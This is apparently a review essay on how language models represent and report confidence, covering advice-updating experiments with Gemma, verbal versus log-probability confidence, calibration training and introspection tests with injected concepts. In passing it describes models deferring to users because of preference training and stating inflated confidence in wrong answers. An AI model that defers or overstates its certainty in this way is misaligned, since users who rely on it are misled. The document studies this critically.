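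The second prompt also either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". An experimenter cannot hide a person's first answer from them in this way, because they remember it. Gemma answered 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of conditions.

To judge the size of Gemma's revisions, the researchers compared them with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule. If Gemma's confidence in its first answer is p and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, the new confidence should be

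p′ = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

For example, if p is 0.80 and a is 0.70, confidence should fall to 0.63, and Gemma should keep its answer. Under the formula, Gemma should change its answer only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. An adviser with 50 percent accuracy should have no effect because it is no better than a coin toss.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed its answer much too easily. The table shows the confidence below which it switched more than half the time after opposing advice.

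| Adviser's accuracy | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Across all levels of accuracy, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount. In the example above, that would lower its confidence from 0.80 to 0.37. Agreeing advice changed it by only 1.10 times the ideal amount.

Gemma switched answers after 39 percent of opposing advice when it could see its first answer, compared with 85 percent when that answer was hidden. With no advice or agreeing advice, it never switched. The next table shows the average difference between Gemma's confidence in its first answer and the ideal observer's. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

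| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agreeing | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposing | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Gemma looks fairly accurate when it sees both its answer and opposing advice, but only because two large errors partly cancel. After the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer, the opposing advice still had twice the ideal effect.

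The boost needs explaining, because Gemma's own answer gave it no new information about the city. In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, a person's own answer can be useful evidence if she has lost access to the reasons behind it. But Gemma was given the whole question again, and when it wasn't shown its answer, its average confidence was the same as before.

Gemma might have counted the same evidence twice, once from the question and once from its answer. That would raise confidence from 0.75 to 0.90, because the odds would go from 3 to 9. But double counting can raise confidence by at most about 0.15 from any starting point, so it cannot fully explain an average rise of 0.21.

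Kumaran and colleagues tested three other explanations. One was that Gemma might have been copying its first answer. To test this, they gave it an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, and sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 75 percent of the planted wrong answers but only 9 percent of its own answers.

The effect was just as strong with invented cities, when the prompt listed all the latitudes Gemma needed. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that Gemma gave more weight to text in the prompt than to knowledge from training.

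Finally, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared, with Gemma switching 33 percent of the time when it could see the answer and 31 percent when it couldn't. An ideal observer would give more weight to another model's answer than to seeing its own again, because only the other model's answer is new evidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency. Training on conversations in which speakers stick to their answers might produce the same behaviour without such a drive.

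The excessive response to opposing advice may have a different cause, since training on human preferences can make models defer to users. But the researchers point out that a model that was only deferring should also overreact to agreement, which Gemma hardly did. People often have the reverse bias and give extra weight to information that supports a choice they have made.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, also stuck to answers they could see. GPT-4o overreacted to opposing advice too, but the researchers could not measure this in o1-preview because they had no access to its probabilities. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. Newer models may behave differently.

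Gemma's signal therefore partly meets the requirement to update on new evidence. It moved in the right direction, responded more to better advisers, and made answers that started with high confidence less likely to change. The changes were often the wrong size, but human feelings are not perfect Bayesian estimates either.

A larger limitation is that the study measures confidence as the probability of an option. Naming option a in the prompt as the adviser's answer could make Gemma more likely to output "a" without Gemma reassessing how reliable its own answer is. The study shows that a first-order signal takes in evidence, but it does not test whether the evaluation Gemma stores after an answer also changes.

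The study also gives some evidence that Gemma's confidence is comparable across tasks. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma's revisions on factual questions, using its initial confidence, the advice and whether its answer was visible. With the same weights, the statistical model also predicted Gemma's revisions on maths problems well. This would be surprising if a given level of confidence meant something quite different in maths. But advice and visibility also had large effects, so a good overall fit is only modest evidence for a common scale.

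Evidence about a model's own record differs from advice about one answer. According to Liu and colleagues, Cash and others found that models struggle to adjust their confidence after seeing how they did on a task, whereas people can. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes one chatbot as bad at the drawing game Pictionary and unaware of it. According to Proust, learning about a bias does not directly change a person's feeling either, but it can change how the person acts on it. A fair test would therefore measure both whether a model's confidence falls after poor results and whether the model acts more cautiously.

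### What lasts beyond an answer

Once Gemma has processed the line break after an answer, its activations at that position do not change. Gemma can use the evaluation stored there when it processes later tokens, but new evidence cannot alter it. Gemma has to compute any revised evaluation at later positions, where the old one remains available.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* points out that a model computes the same activations whenever it processes the same preceding text. A program can therefore restore the model's earlier doubt without storing the activations, by saving the whole conversation and giving it to the model again. If the program saves only a summary, such as "the composer lived in Vienna", the model may treat a guess as fact.

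A model's doubt may last through a conversation but still change in the wrong way. Liu and colleagues describe experiments by Prasad and Nguyen in which models debated each other over several turns. The models' confidence tended to rise during the debates, and opponents were sometimes so confident that they could not both be justified.

A new conversation normally starts without the text of the old one, and using a model does not by itself change its weights, so the model has to compute its confidence again if someone repeats a question. The experiments with hidden answers give some idea of how stable that confidence is. Gemma's average confidence hardly changed when it received no advice and could not see its first answer, although it gave a different answer about 12 percent of the time.

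The model loses anything it learned from the first conversation. A traveller who went to the wrong platform last week will trust her memory of the platform less today. But if a user corrects a model's answer about the composer, the model will be as confident as before in the next conversation, unless a program has saved the correction and put it in the prompt.

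## Whether stated confidence reflects the internal signal

A user who asks a model where the composer lived sees only what the model writes. If the model adds that it is 90 percent sure, she may not check the answer. Whether she should trust that number depends partly on how the model produced it.

A faithful report of confidence must meet two conditions. First, the internal signal must help cause the statement, so that a different signal would have led to a different statement. Suppose a model writes "90 percent" about famous composers and "30 percent" about obscure ones only because people talk that way. Its statements would roughly match its internal confidence, because it also knows more about famous composers, but that confidence would not have caused them. Second, the statement must preserve the information in the signal. If a model's internal confidence is 0.3 for one answer, 0.6 for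 another and 0.9 for a third, and it writes "90 percent" each time, the differences are lost.

A model can report its internal signal faithfully and still be confident in a wrong answer, because the signal may be high for a popular misconception. The report may also match one signal but not another, since the probability of the answer's tokens, the spread of sampled answers and the evaluation stored after an answer often differ.

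### How human and model reports compare

In the studies that Steyvers and Peters review, confidence calculated from token probabilities consistently separates right answers from wrong ones better than models' stated confidence does. They conclude that the uncertainty models represent internally differs from the uncertainty they express. They compare the token-based measures to how long rats wait for a food reward, which increases with the rats' confidence in a choice.

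When given the same tasks, people and language models both tend to be overconfident, and their confidence ratings can be about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Models also translate words such as "likely" and "almost certainly" into numbers much as people do on average. But knowing what these words mean is different from using them to describe one's own uncertainty. When interpreting uncertain statements, models are worse than people at keeping the speaker's beliefs separate from their own.

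*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on what verbal confidence represents or where it comes from. It cites cases in which a model gives answer A with 100 percent confidence and then, in a second sample, answer B with 95 percent. These numbers can't both be good estimates of the probability that the answer is correct. They would make more sense as measures of how committed the model was to the answer it had just given.

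### Confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran tested this idea by comparing how well confidence predicts an answer's correctness and how well it predicts the model's later decision to give that answer to a user. Each model first answered a question. A new prompt then showed it the question and its answer and asked it to rate its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Another prompt showed the same question and answer and asked the model either to give the answer to a user or to abstain by saying "I don't know". The rating prompt did not mention this choice.

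The main measure is the decision–truth gap:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

A positive gap means that confidence predicts the model's choice better than it predicts the truth. These are the AUROCs for four models that answered four-choice factual questions without written reasoning:

| Model | Verbal confidence: correctness | Verbal confidence: abstention | Log-probability: correctness | Log-probability: abstention |
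|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.623 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.663 | 0.635 |
| GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 | 0.653 | 0.734 | 0.673 |

Verbal confidence had a positive gap in all four models. When Kumaran added a set of ten-choice exam questions, the median gap across the eight combinations of model and dataset was 0.13 for verbal confidence and 0.02 for log-probability confidence. Log-probabilities usually predicted correctness and abstention about equally well, rather than showing the opposite pattern to verbal confidence. On the factual questions, however, their gap was clearly positive for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o.

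Kumaran then tested four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning switched on. Verbal confidence had a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16. Log-probabilities are harder to interpret in these models because researchers often measure them after the model has settled on an answer. Verbal confidence predicted correctness better than log-probabilities in four of the seven comparisons where both were available.

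A positive gap can arise even if confidence is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a woman roughly estimates her chance of being right on each question and withholds every answer she rates below 60 percent. Her estimates predict perfectly which answers she withholds, with an AUROC of 1, but they predict correctness less well because they are rough.

Kumaran tried to rule this out by removing from the verbal ratings whatever the log-probabilities could predict. In the non-reasoning models, what remained still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). He concludes that verbal confidence has a separate component related to commitment. When he instead removed from the log-probabilities whatever the ratings could predict, what remained predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

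However, random errors in the woman's estimates would give the same result. When she overestimates her chances of being right, she is both more confident and more likely to give her answer, so her errors predict whether she answers but not whether she is right. Kumaran expects such errors to predict neither, but this is true only if they arise after the choice, for example when she turns her estimate into a rating. The remainder could therefore be a readiness to commit, or the error in a single estimate of correctness that the model uses both to state its confidence and to decide whether to answer.

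In some combinations, the remainder was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Kumaran takes this as evidence that the model is not purely estimating correctness. But the subtraction can produce this reversal if both measures reflect something unrelated to correctness, such as how familiar a question looks.

The prompts may also have contributed to the gap. The rating and the choice both came from prompts that showed the model its answer, whereas the log-probabilities came from a prompt that did not. Gemma 3 12B becomes much more confident when it can see its earlier answer, so seeing the answer could have affected both the ratings and the choices, linking them to each other but not to the log-probabilities.

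### Commitment inside Gemma

Kumaran also trained probes on activations at the post-answer position, using a prompt that showed Gemma its answer but did not yet ask it to choose. In Gemma 4, one probe predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The figures for Gemma 3 were 0.95 and 0.64. At the end of the question, the Gemma 4 figures were 0.68 for the choice and 0.53 for correctness. But that position comes before the list of options, so the comparison cannot show whether the signal depends on having answered or only on having seen the possible answers.

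The directions for the choice and for correctness were almost at right angles, with cosines of −0.01 in Gemma 4 and −0.025 in Gemma 3. Verbal confidence and log-probability confidence still appear to be related inside the models, since their steering vectors had cosines of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers of Gemma 4 and about 0.80 in Gemma 3.

The right angle between the two directions is also weaker evidence of separate signals than it may seem, because two such directions can still share a component. A probe that predicts correctness only moderately well also estimates its direction noisily, and when the activations have thousands of dimensions, this noise tends to push the cosine towards zero.

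The steering experiment is more informative. Kumaran built a vector from Gemma 4's high and low verbal ratings, removed the part it shared with the log-probability vector, and added the rest at the last token of the prompt that asked Gemma to choose. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma abstained on only about 15 percent of questions without steering. Steering with the part specific to log-probabilities also changed how often Gemma abstained.

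Kumaran and colleagues had already changed how often Gemma 3 abstained, but they used a vector built while abstaining was an option. The new vector came from ratings that Gemma gave before anyone mentioned abstaining, so its effect is better evidence that a rating and a choice can draw on the same state. The test covered 200 questions in one model, which was deciding whether to keep an answer rather than whether to attempt one. Steering with random vectors of the same size would help rule out a general disturbance as the cause.

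This state plays a similar role to a feeling of rightness. Both concern an answer that already exists, and both affect whether the person or model keeps it. But in the non-reasoning models, verbal confidence was poor at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUROCs between about 0.5 and 0.7, so the state behind it may not pass the tracking test.

The questions were unusually hard, though. In at least three quarters of their errors on the four-choice questions, the models picked the wrong option closest in meaning to the right one. Gemma 3's stated confidence predicted correctness better on open trivia questions. People's confidence is also unreliable on misleading questions, as Koriat showed with word pairs. Kumaran notes that researchers have not typically tested whether human confidence predicts a later decision better than it predicts correctness, so a similar gap may exist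 in people.

### What the words leave out

Zhang and colleagues directly compared models' stated confidence with their internal confidence, but did not examine the function of either. In eight tasks with fixed answer options, 30 models chose an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers also calculated the probability each model had assigned to its chosen option.

The two measures had a correlation of 0.48 when averaged over all the questions in each combination of task, model and prompt. From one question to the next, the average correlation was only 0.135, which means one measure accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in the other. In Kumaran's non-reasoning models, log-probabilities accounted for between 2 and 16 percent of the variation in verbal ratings on the scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

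Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" because many different internal states produce the same few ratings, often 8 or 10. Models whose ratings were more spread out tended to have higher correlations between stated confidence and the internal signal. But a wider spread also went with larger differences between the two, which is possible because ratings can be in the right order and still be much too high.

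Changing the prompt shifted the models' confidence ratings more easily than it brought them closer to the internal probabilities. Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant text to the start of a prompt made models state higher confidence, and in each case their ratings followed the internal probabilities less closely. Telling models to reflect their final-layer probabilities made no significant difference. When a prompt included example answers that all had the same rating, the models' own ratings tended to cluster.

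The correlations are low partly because the probabilities varied so little. Many of the larger instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions, gave almost every answer they chose a probability close to 1. The models also gave their ratings along with their answers, so the study did not test whether having them rate the finished answer in a separate step would raise the correlations.

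A high correlation between stated confidence and the internal signal also does not show that the signal causes the stated confidence. On one task, which asks models to find a humorous misspelling of a name, accuracy was low but the correlation was high. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stated confidence may have followed how familiar the name looked. If familiarity also affected the probabilities, the two measures would agree without either causing the other.

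The ratings were still somewhat useful. In a small test, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and took a vote. Weighting each answer by its rating, instead of counting all answers equally, raised accuracy from 73.1 percent to 78.3 percent.

### Components that raise stated confidence

A model could overstate its confidence because its internal signal is too high or because some part of the model raises the stated number above that signal. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for parts that raise the stated number in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

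For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation in which the model appeared to have given the right answer. Everything else stayed the same. They measured the model's leaning towards a high rating just before it wrote one:

L = average logit of high ratings − average logit of low ratings

High ratings ran from 70 to 99 and low ratings from 0 to 30. On some questions, L fell sharply when the right answer replaced the model's wrong one, so the model had leaned towards a higher rating for its own mistake than for the right answer. The researchers used these questions to find which connections between components contributed most to the difference.

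Most of each model's leading components were the same across three datasets, and those that mattered individually were mainly in the middle and late layers. On the two open-ended datasets, removing the top 3,000 connections, less than 0.6 percent of the total, reduced L by 74 to 79 percent. On one of these datasets, steering the ten leading components against the high-confidence direction reduced calibration error from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. Calibration improved less on multiple-choice exam questions.

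Lower calibration error doesn't mean that the ratings became more faithful. Suppose a model is right on 20 percent of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 20 percent. Its calibration error is zero, but its ratings say nothing about which answers are right. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is

0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16

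Llama had a Brier score of 0.161 with the steering that gave it the lowest calibration error. Almost constant confidence ratings could produce both that score and that calibration error if Llama's accuracy was near 20 percent. Comparing AUROC before and after steering would show whether the ratings became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Zhao and colleagues also found that these components respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is right. They suggest that the components bias the model towards high confidence by default. This fits Kumaran's idea that ratings reflect the model's commitment to its answer. But Zhao and colleagues chose questions on which the models favoured their own wrong answer over the right one, which made the study more likely to find components that support whatever answer the model has given.

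A default leaning toward high confidence would also help explain why stated confidence loses some of the information in the internal signal. Adding 40 points to internal estimates of 20, 50, 70 and 90 percent would give ratings of 60, 90, and then 100 for both of the last two, because the scale stops there. The first two ratings would still be in the right order, but the last two would no longer differ.

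### How training changes the report

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Steyvers and Peters suggest that this post-training discourages models from expressing uncertainty, because the people whose preferences guide the training tend to prefer answers that don't express it. A model could learn to sound sure in this way even if its internal signal didn't change.

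Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The average calibration error for stated confidence was 0.287 in instruction-tuned models and 0.191 in models without that training. The instruction-tuned models' ratings followed the internal probabilities slightly more closely (0.172 against 0.118), but the difference was not statistically significant. These were finished models that also received different kinds of prompts, so we cannot tell from this comparison which part of the training made the ratings worse. Zhao and colleagues propose tracking, across successive stages of training, the components that raise confidence.

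Training can also improve the report. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state how uncertain it was, using the spread of its own sampled answers as the target. They converted the answers to each question into vectors that represent their meaning, compared every pair, and arranged the similarities in a matrix. They then calculated the entropy of the matrix from its eigenvalues λᵢ, a set of numbers that describes how the similarities are distributed:

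H = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ

If two answers have the same meaning, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and H is 0. If they are completely unrelated, both eigenvalues are 0.5, and H is 0.69. Like semantic entropy, H is higher when answers differ in meaning, but it also reflects how similar they are. The researchers rescaled H into u_target, a probability that the answer is wrong.

During training, the model read a question and an answer it had already given, reasoned in writing about its uncertainty, and stated a probability u that the answer was wrong. Its reward was

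R = 1 − max(0.05, |u − u_target|)

If the target was 0.40 and the model stated 0.30, it received a reward of 0.90. Any stated confidence within 0.05 of the target earned the maximum of 0.95. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy with a reward based on whether each answer was right. They tested both copies on new factual questions and on school maths problems, which neither had seen in this training.

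| Version of the model | Calibration error, factual (%) | AUROC, factual | Calibration error, maths (%) | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.0 | 0.519 | 32.2 | 0.538 |
| Untrained, with written reasoning | 34.2 | 0.662 | 22.3 | 0.622 |
| Trained on correctness | 15.7 | 0.834 | 33.3 | 0.669 |
| Trained on entropy | 7.2 | 0.815 | 3.2 | 0.667 |

The entropy training also made the model's statements follow the target much more closely. On factual questions, the rank correlation between the two, which measures how well two orderings agree, rose from 0.03 to 0.67. So a model that reports its uncertainty badly can learn to report it much better. On maths, however, most of the gain was in calibration, and the trained model separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than the untrained model did when it reasoned in writing first.

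### Access or a learned convention

The trained model states its uncertainty in a single run, without seeing the sampled answers used to compute the target. It could use activations that indicate how much its answers would vary, since probes trained by Kossen and colleagues show that several models contain this information. It could also have learned that questions about minor composers usually have high targets, and state high uncertainty for any such question. The target makes this second method easier because it depends only on the question, not on which answer the model gave.

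Researchers could test whether a model's stated confidence depends on its own state by teaching it a minor composer's biography without any further training on confidence. If it does, the model should express more confidence about where he lived but not about other minor composers. If the model has only learned which questions are usually hard, its stated uncertainty about him should stay high. Researchers could also change the activations that predict the spread of the model's answers, keep the text the same, and check whether its stated confidence changes.

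If a model had to learn to link its stated confidence to an internal signal, that isn't evidence that it lacks access to the signal. People also have to learn what "probably" means and when to say it. According to Steyvers and Peters, feedback, reflective reasoning and training aimed at particular biases can make people's confidence more accurate. People may also have reasons to report more or less confidence than their accuracy warrants, for example when a confident mistake would have especially bad consequences. So whether someone says "I'm fairly sure" depends on convention and on their situation, as well as on how sure they feel.

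But before she learned those words, her feeling already kept her searching for a name or made her check a sum, and the words gave her another use for it. The steering results suggest that Gemma 4 may be similar, since the state behind its ratings also affects whether it keeps its answer. Jenane and colleagues trained only the model's statement of confidence. Their method deliberately leaves the answers unchanged, and it lets developers wait until the model has answered before switching on the weights added in training. Their results do not show whether the trained model would also abstain or search more often when it states that an answer is probably wrong.

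## Self-monitoring or a judgement about the question

A teacher can often predict which quiz questions her students will get wrong without examining her own memory, because she knows which topics are obscure and which wrong answers sound right. Similarly, a language model that expresses doubt about where a composer lived might be judging that questions about minor composers are hard, or that the sentence "he lived in Vienna" is probably false, without representing anything about itself.

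If a model judges only the question, its confidence should be the same whatever answer it gives. If it judges the whole sentence, its confidence should depend on the answer, but not on who gave it or how they arrived at it. Either judgement could help a model decide when to abstain or search, but it would be a judgement about music history rather than about the model itself. The objection has some support, since in Ackerman's Delegate Game surface features of the questions often predicted delegation at least as well as the models' own uncertainty did.

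### Monkeys that decline a test

Psychologists had this argument about animals first. In *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember* (2001), Robert Hampton showed monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let them choose whether to take a memory test. The test was to pick the picture out of four. A right answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining the test earned a food pellet, which the monkeys liked less than peanuts. On some trials they had to take the test.

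The monkeys did better on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. They also declined the test more often when Hampton had shown them no picture. Since they chose before seeing the four options, they could not have been reacting to how hard the test looked.

In 2003, David Smith, Wendy Shields and David Washburn reviewed similar work on perception. In one task, a monkey judged whether a box on a screen was densely or sparsely filled, and could skip to an easier trial. Monkeys, like people, skipped most often when the density was close to the boundary between sparse and dense. But a monkey could also learn that boxes of middling density rarely bring a reward, and skip them for that reason.

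Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that experiments of both kinds have a first-order explanation, which needs only beliefs and desires about the world. Beliefs vary in strength. A monkey with a faint memory of the picture only weakly expects to get a peanut, so it prefers the guaranteed pellet. The weakness of the memory affects the choice directly, and nothing in the monkey has to represent the memory as weak.

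Defenders of animal metacognition replied with harder tests. Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007) taught monkeys to bet on their perceptual judgements, and the monkeys then bet sensibly in a memory task as well. This transfer is hard to explain as a habit attached to particular images. It is weaker evidence against Carruthers's account, because weak beliefs can arise in any task. Evaluativists such as Proust reply instead that a monkey can evaluate its own memory without a concept of memory.

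Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, credit progress in this debate to combining behavioural evidence with neural recordings. Their example is an experiment by Kepecs and colleagues (2008), in which rats judged which of two smells was stronger in a mixture. Some neurons fired according to how likely the rat's choice was to be right, and the rats abandoned trials more often when that likelihood was low. The rats therefore had a confidence signal that affected their behaviour. But Kepecs and colleagues could model this signal using the same evidence that produced the choice, so Carruthers could accept it too.

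### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues propose two conditions that an experiment must meet to show that a model introspects. One is privileged access, which means that the model's report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. An experiment fails this condition if a simple classifier can predict the report from the words of the question.

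Second-order computation means that the model represents something about its own representations. Privileged access doesn't guarantee this. A program that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever a vector inside a model exceeds a certain length could detect tampering very reliably, using information that isn't in the prompt, but it would be reacting only to length. Taking internal states as input isn't enough either, since every layer of a transformer does that. A model uses its own activations even when it classifies a film review as positive, which nobody calls introspection.

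Singh and colleagues compare the distinction to the one in programming between an ordinary program, which uses the values in its memory, and a reflective program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

They are looking for introspection in a strong sense, meaning a dedicated capacity to inspect one's own states. They accept that a model could more easily meet a weaker standard, under which people know their own minds through the same kind of inference they use to understand others. They also admit they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

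### Labels that the input gives away

Singh and colleagues first re-examined an experiment from *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. In that experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was given short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and its activations were recorded. Each sentence was labelled according to whether its activations had a high or low value when projected onto a chosen direction. The model was then shown labelled sentences and asked to label new ones. It did so better than chance, and the paper concluded that it could monitor its activations.

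One of their directions came from a probe trained to distinguish ethical from unethical actions, so the model could have succeeded by linking one label to bad behaviour. When Singh and colleagues trained the probe on shuffled labels instead, its direction no longer corresponded to ethics, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. Other directions came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. For these directions, a classifier that used only the model's initial word vectors, before any layer had processed them, was at least as accurate as the model.

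The result with shuffled labels is weaker evidence than it seems. A direction fitted to random labels may play no part in the model's processing, and people would presumably also fail to report an arbitrary pattern in their brain activity. A functional epistemic feeling requires access to one useful signal, not to every direction in the activations.

A second experiment is closer to uncertainty. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) gave models statements that contradicted what they had learned, such as a claim that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how readily each answer, Paris or Rome, could be decoded from the model's activations, and sorted the results into three levels. After seeing 30 labelled examples, the model had to predict the level for new questions. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the same labels using only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France"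 and "Rome". These are the accuracies:

| Model | Answer measured | Model's prediction | Classifier using two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Learned in training | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | Stated in the prompt | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Learned in training | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Stated in the prompt | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The classifier didn't receive the sentence containing the false claim, so it had no information about the conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on something simple, such as how common the names are.

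The classifier had an advantage, because it learned from about 450 examples instead of 30. Its success shows that the names contain enough information to predict the labels, but not that the model used them that way. The model also learns the initial vectors in training, so they are not purely "input" and may reflect how often each name appeared in the training data. A person's familiarity with a name counts as part of her own state. A test that treats the model's familiarity with a name as a property of the question may therefore rule out the cue that human feelings of knowing rely on.

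### Detecting an injected thought

A researcher can guarantee privileged access by changing the model's activations but not the prompt. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their minds and would do so on some trials. On those trials, he added a vector for a concept to the activations, then asked the model whether it noticed anything and what the thought was about.

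Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, detected and named the concept on about 20 percent of trials when the researchers injected it at the most effective layer and strength, according to Knowledge Atlas' summary of the paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The model rarely reported an injection when there was none. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues report moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was acting as its post-trained assistant character, and they conclude that post-training largely produces the ability.

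Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with large open models. They found that the models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

This failure matters less to a comparison with epistemic feelings than what the models detect. A man who leaves home without his umbrella also feels that something is missing before he knows what it is.

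Singh and colleagues point out that "someone changed my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on the same trials in Lindsey's design. To separate the two claims, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by the concept's name.

When the models could report only an injection or nothing, several reported injections on gaslight trials. Gemma 3 27B did so on 48.5 percent of gaslight trials, compared with 10.9 percent of trials with a real injection and no ordinary trials. These answers are somewhat reasonable, since "I injected a thought" might seem the better of the two descriptions for a prompt that insists the model is obsessed with apples.

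Singh and colleagues therefore also let the models answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one version of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B gave these answers, in percent:

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injection | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Gaslight prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

Llama detected most injections but attributed them to the prompt almost as often as to the activations. Its answers still contained a little information about the source. When Llama reported that something had happened, it classified it as an injection 52 percent of the time after a real injection and 38 percent after a gaslight prompt. With the other version of the instructions, it did no better than chance overall, and the other models also failed to distinguish the two conditions.

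The choice of layer may have made the task harder. The researchers added the vector at the layer where each model detected injections most accurately, which for Llama-3.1-70B was layer 2 of 80. Adding a concept that early may have much the same effect as adding words about it to the prompt, which would leave the model little to distinguish. Repeating the three-way test with injections at middle layers would show how much the layer matters.

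Training can improve a model's detection of injected concepts. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that learned to report brief injections of concepts absent from its training examples. Singh and colleagues cite another trained model that detected 95.5 percent of injections with no false alarms. They set such models aside because training may install a mechanism for this one task.

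None of these experiments tests whether a model can detect that its answer is unreliable. An injected concept is a disturbance from outside, while a wrong answer usually comes from the model working normally. A model that detected every injection might still miss its own ordinary mistakes.

### A model and its near twin

Another test for privileged access is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than it predicts a very similar model's. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) ran this test on 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

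They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model's direct preference comes from the probabilities it gives the two sentences:

Δ_direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

If the model gives the first sentence 20 times the probability of the second, Δ_direct is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and calculated a second preference, Δ_meta, from the probabilities of its possible replies. If the model's replies draw on its own knowledge, its Δ_meta should follow its own Δ_direct more closely than it follows another model's.

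Models were accurate by both methods, but the two methods often gave different answers for the same model. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then compared models on the 294 pairs that had produced the most disagreement. A model's replies were better at predicting the preferences of models more similar to it, but the researchers found no further advantage when the replies were used to predict the model's own preferences. They report the same conclusion for a word-prediction task.

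One of their analyses could miss introspection. Suppose a model's replies are its own preferences plus random noise, and they correlate with those preferences at 0.40. If another model's preferences correlate with the first model's at 0.90, the replies should correlate with the second model's preferences at 0.90 × 0.40, or 0.36. The same trend predicts 0.40 at a similarity of 1, which matches the first model's correlation with its own preferences. A regression that controls for similarity would therefore find no special effect of being the same model, even though the replies reflect only the model's own preferences and noise.

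Song and colleagues also compared types of pairs, which avoids this problem. A model's replies did not predict its own preferences statistically significantly better than they predicted those of a copy trained from a different random start, a version with or without instruction training, or another member of the same family. A copy may be so similar that any difference is too small to detect. The comparison with other family members is more informative because those models differ more.

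Researchers could use the same design to study a model's preference for one sentence over another and its confidence in an answer, although the two are different. For confidence, they could take two similar models that make different mistakes and check whether each model's confidence ratings predict its own mistakes better than the other model's.

The strongest positive evidence for privileged access comes from a different method. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and others (2025) trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which flat to buy. Random weights determined how much each person cared about each feature, and the weights never appeared in the training data. The model's reports of how much each feature mattered correlated at 0.54 with the weights driving its choices. Other models could not have guessed these weights from common sense. However, training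 may have stored facts about the preferences along with the preferences. The reports are also about lasting dispositions, whereas a feeling of doubt is about what is happening now.

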